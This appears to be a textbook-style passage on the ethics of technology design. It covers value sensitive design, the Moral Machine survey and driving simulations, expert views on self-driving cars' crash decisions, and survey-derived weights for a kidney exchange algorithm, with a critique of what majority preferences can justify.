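Noticing a problem is only the first of Rest's four components of moral behaviour. An engineer who notices that a face dataset contains few dark-skinned people still has to find out how much this affects the system's errors, whether fixing it is her job, and what she could do in the time available. She may then have to persuade a manager to delay the release.

The studies in Boyd and Shilton's review reveal little about this last step. Only 40 of the 108 measured judgement, mostly by asking people to evaluate somebody else's conduct or say what they would do. Telling a researcher that you would delay a release has no consequences, so such answers may not show what people would do at work.

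A University of Sydney project on technology workers has found that ethical tensions at work can be distressing, and that they arise within and between teams, across organisations and in society. Training engineers to notice more problems won't resolve a conflict with the company's business model, and may make their jobs more stressful. *Practitioner Trajectories of Engagement with Ethics-Focused Method Creation* (2022) cites research showing that practitioners mostly don't know the tools meant to help them with ethical problems, and that these tools often don't suit the complexity of everyday design work. Even a clear warning from outside may change nothing, as with the patient group's early objection to the liver score's five-year limit.

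### Value sensitive design

Value sensitive design is the best-known method for making designers think about values. Batya Friedman, co-author of the 1995 interviews, developed it with colleagues. It has three kinds of step, which a team can repeat in any order.

- In the **conceptual** step, designers work out whom the system will affect, which values are at stake and where those values conflict. They include people who never use the system themselves, such as the women whose slides a cervical scanner reads.
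- In the **empirical** step, they find out what those people care about and how they behave, for example through interviews, surveys or experiments.
- In the **technical** step, they examine how existing designs help or hinder the values, and build something better.

In an early project, Friedman's team applied the method to cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise visitors. The team worked out what informed consent would require, including that people understand what they are agreeing to, and found that existing browsers did not meet these requirements. It then modified a browser to show cookies as they arrived and tested the design with users.

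The cookie project showed that the method can produce a working design. The team cared about consent from the start, so the project couldn't show that they would have overlooked it without the method. Boyd used the same three steps to build an online guide that helps engineers understand an ethical problem and find a technical remedy. She watched engineers tackle a bias problem without a tool, with a draft and with a fuller toolkit, then tested a prototype on engineers and ethics researchers. Her studies provide useful evidence about the guide, but they don't show whether value sensitive design works better than another way of designing one. To test that, researchers could give similar teams the same task, teach only some of them the method, and have independent judges look for harms each design overlooked.

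Value sensitive design is one of many methods for addressing values in design. Shilton's *Values and Ethics in Human-Computer Interaction* reviews 30 years of work on them. A common objection to value sensitive design is that it identifies values without establishing which should prevail. The designers of a medical scanner could learn that patients disagree about false alarms and misses and still not know where to set the threshold. One response is to ask a very large number of people.

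### The Moral Machine

The largest survey of this kind is the Moral Machine, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018. Visitors to a website saw a self-driving car that could not avoid a fatal crash and chose which of two groups it should kill. The researchers varied the characters at random to estimate how much each feature changed a character's chance of being spared. They collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

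People most strongly preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They also tended to spare people crossing the road legally, and to favor people of high social status, such as executives, over homeless people.

Preferences varied between countries. The preference for the young was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries that included Japan and China, and stronger in a group that included much of Latin America. The Latin American group also had a weaker preference for humans over pets. People in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more lenient towards pedestrians who crossed illegally. Respondents were volunteers, and many were young, college-educated men, so the national averages may not represent each country well.

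Critics say the dilemmas are too simple and too much like a game. A real car can seldom determine that exactly two outcomes are possible, and it cannot reliably tell an executive from a homeless person.

### Driving simulations

The game-like format probably didn't create the main preferences. *Goodness behind a wheel* (Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues, 2026) reviews virtual reality experiments in which people driving down a two-lane road had to choose which obstacle to hit. The drivers also tended to spare humans over animals, larger groups over individuals and the young over the old, although pavements and crossings could affect their willingness to sacrifice someone. Another experiment found no significant difference between written dilemmas, videos and virtual reality.

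These simulations make the choice feel more real, but they still concern rare disasters. Cecchini and colleagues therefore studied ordinary driving. In one of their stories, a parent taking a child to school reaches a yellow light. Versions of the story differ in whether the parent is caring or abusive, whether the parent stops or speeds up, and whether the child arrives on time or misses school after a minor collision. The researchers gave such stories to 457 ethicists as text or video clips, and showed films to 146 students on a 360-degree screen. Participants rated what the driver did from 1 (not at all acceptable) to 10 (completely acceptable). The table gives the average difference each feature made to these ratings. The students also estimated what society would accept, but the table uses only their personal ratings.

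| Difference in rating | Ethicists, text | Ethicists, video | Students, 360-degree film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good rather than bad character | +1.06 | +3.72 | +3.27 |
| Obeying rather than breaking a traffic rule | −1.37 | +1.66 | +0.88 |
| No collision rather than a collision | +1.97 | +0.13 | +0.73 |

The ethicists who read the stories thought breaking the rule was more acceptable than obeying it, while those who watched the videos thought the opposite. Cecchini and colleagues say they have no compelling explanation for the difference. Even professional ethicists' answers can depend on the format of the survey, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to program a car with people's moral judgements.

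The driver's character mattered most overall, but the bad drivers were strikingly cruel, such as an abusive parent or someone who mistreated a stray dog. Milder examples might have had less effect. All the drivers were also human. Cecchini and colleagues suggest that an automated car could show good character by braking gently and being courteous at junctions. Perhaps it could, but those driving habits are very different from the behaviour participants were reacting to.

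Ethicists who preferred different moral theories gave similar ratings. The researchers take this as a hopeful sign that designers could program cars with shared values, but it may only show that people agree more easily when little is at stake. Among the students, those who cared most about rules seemed to rate rule-breakers slightly higher than rule-followers. This may be an artefact, because the researchers left out the films in which everything was good or everything was bad. In the remaining films, two-thirds of the rule-breakers had a good character, compared with a third of the rule-followers.

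### What vehicle experts think about a machine that kills

The people who build and regulate automated cars have more influence over them than most survey respondents do. For *‘That’s just weird’* (2025), Milford, Elger and Shaw interviewed 46 of these experts, 33 of whom had direct experience of developing such cars. In the interviews, held in 2022 and 2023, they asked the experts whether a car's decision to kill someone differs from a human driver's.

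Sixteen experts said that a self-driving car doesn't really make moral decisions itself. Most of them attributed the decisions to the designers, and some to the training data or the car's surroundings. Others thought cars do decide, but without the empathy or gut feeling that moral decisions need. One expert found the idea of a machine with a moral compass "just weird". Six worried that nobody could trace why a car acted as it did.

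It seems consistent to say both that programmers make the decision and that the decision is opaque, though Milford and colleagues see a contradiction. Programmers can choose the data and the goal, and so be responsible for the system, without being able to predict or explain what it does in each crash. Similarly, the cervical scanner's engineers don't know which women will receive a wrong result.

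Some experts disliked the idea of every car making the same choice, when human drivers' choices would vary. Milford and colleagues doubt that any trained ethicist would base moral decisions on a statistical distribution. But a better version of the objection is that if every car protects its passengers by swerving towards the cycle lane, cyclists bear all the risk, whereas human drivers' varied reactions spread it, though not necessarily fairly. Another expert pointed out that uniformity also helps when people want cars to slow down near a school, because a software update can change every car's behaviour by the next day.

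The experts who preferred the machine mostly argued that a driver in an emergency acts on reflex, while a car could use more information and decide faster, though they accepted that the cars of the time were not yet that good. One thought that bereaved families might find a death easier to accept with no "face to blame", which resembles Danaher's case for responsibility gaps. Another argued that a driver who swerves in panic does not intend to kill anyone, but a company that decides in advance whom its cars will hit has something closer to intent. That seems right, and it is a reason to judge the company's rule as we would judge a public policy rather than an accident.

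One expert said that a human must approve either the rule or the action. This would let the car act alone in the final second if a human had already approved the rule, and it is close to Moor's view that people should set a machine's priorities. Milford and colleagues wanted to explore the range of opinions, so the number of experts who raised each point doesn't show how common it is among experts in general.

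### Turning survey answers into weights for kidney patients

Many people who need a kidney have a relative or friend who is willing to donate but isn't a medical match. A kidney exchange finds swaps in which each donor gives a kidney to another pair's patient. There are so many possible combinations that several countries use an algorithm to choose among them. Someone also has to decide which patients get priority, and committees have often set these priorities ad hoc. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, tried to get them from the public instead.

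Freedman and colleagues first asked 100 people online which patient characteristics a policy for allocating kidneys morally should and should not consider. Age had the most support, with 80 in favour and 10 against, though the instructions had used it as an example. Next came health problems that people can partly control, such as those caused by drinking, and then other health problems. The researchers used these three characteristics to describe eight patients, and asked another 289 people to choose between the patients in each of the 28 possible pairs.

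They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each patient a score. If patients i and j have scores p_i and p_j, the chance that a randomly selected person would choose i is

P(i chosen over j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j).

| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Other major health problem | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 drink a month | None | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
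| 30 | 5 drinks a day | None | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | None | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | None | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

By this model, about 81% of people would choose the first patient over the second, since 1/(1 + 0.236) is 0.81. The scores measure how widely people agree, not how strongly they feel, so this doesn't mean that saving the first patient is four times as important. If everyone had a very slight preference for one patient, that patient's score would be enormously higher than the other's.

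Freedman and colleagues therefore used the scores only to break ties. Their algorithm first finds the largest number of patients who could receive a kidney. It then compares the sets of swaps that reach this number and picks the one whose patients have the highest total score. The algorithm alone decides which patients the tie-break favours, but this can't reduce the number of transplants planned in that round.

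The researchers compared this method with an ordinary algorithm that breaks ties arbitrarily, running each 20 times over five simulated years. Both matched about 62% of the patients. The ordinary algorithm matched each of the eight types at about that rate, but the new one matched the most favoured type nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Almost all the difference was among pairs who are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. When they replaced the scores with weights between 1 and 0.993 in the same order, the results hardly changed.

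So a tie-break can have a large effect, at least for patients who were already at a disadvantage. Putting the number of transplants first is also a value judgement, and participants never voted on it. Freedman and colleagues chose this rule because the survey hadn't asked, for example, whether to save two patients of one type or three of another.

### What a majority preference can justify

One possible argument for such surveys is that a large group is likely to be right. Suppose one choice between two patients is correct, and each of 289 people independently has a 55% chance of making it. The majority will then be right about 96% of the time. But if a shared prejudice lowers each person's chance to 45%, the majority will be wrong about 96% of the time. We can't tell from the sample size which case applies. The participants also had no expert advice about the prognosis for skin cancer in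 remission, so some of their choices may have rested on a factual mistake.

Another, more plausible argument is that voting settles disagreements fairly even if nobody knows the right answer. But a fair vote normally includes the people who have to live with the result. The participants in the kidney survey were 37 years old on average, and they ranked heavy-drinking 70-year-olds last. Freedman and colleagues don't recommend using their weights in practice, and say that a real exchange should involve patients, donors and hospital staff. It is also unclear whose majority should count when preferences differ between countries, as they did in the Moral Machine.

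Some preferences shouldn't count, however many people share them. The average visitor to the Moral Machine favoured executives over homeless people, but few would want an ambulance service to do the same. In 2017, a German government commission on automated driving went further and rejected any distinction by age, sex or physical condition in an unavoidable crash. Freedman and colleagues tried to limit prejudice by including only characteristics that most of the people who mentioned them thought relevant, which excluded race. They acknowledge that subtler biases can remain.

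People may not want to live with the rules they endorse, as with the self-driving cars they approve of but would rather not ride in. Their preferences can also depend on the setting. In *Delegation of moral tasks to automated agents* (Liehner, Brauner and colleagues, 2021), 43 participants could hand driving tasks to an automated system in a city, a hospital or a warehouse. Both the setting and the degree of risk affected whether they did. Answers about cars in general may therefore be a poor guide to what people want in a hospital.

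A lottery is a serious alternative for breaking ties between kidney patients, and it needs no survey. Someone who thinks a 30-year-old has more to gain from a transplant has a reason to favour her, but that reason would be just as good if most people disagreed. Heavy drinking before diagnosis is harder to defend as a criterion unless it predicts how well the transplant will work, and public disapproval of it doesn't make it relevant.

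Still, the alternative to a survey is often a committee whose reasoning patients never see. When a health service has to choose between several morally acceptable rules, public support is a reasonable ground for the choice. A survey can also alert designers to a value judgement they have missed. Participants in the kidney survey strongly favoured the young, whereas the UK's liver score favoured older patients because of a time limit. The contrast might have prompted the score's designers to explain their choice before the scheme began, though asking the public wouldn't have settled which group should come first.
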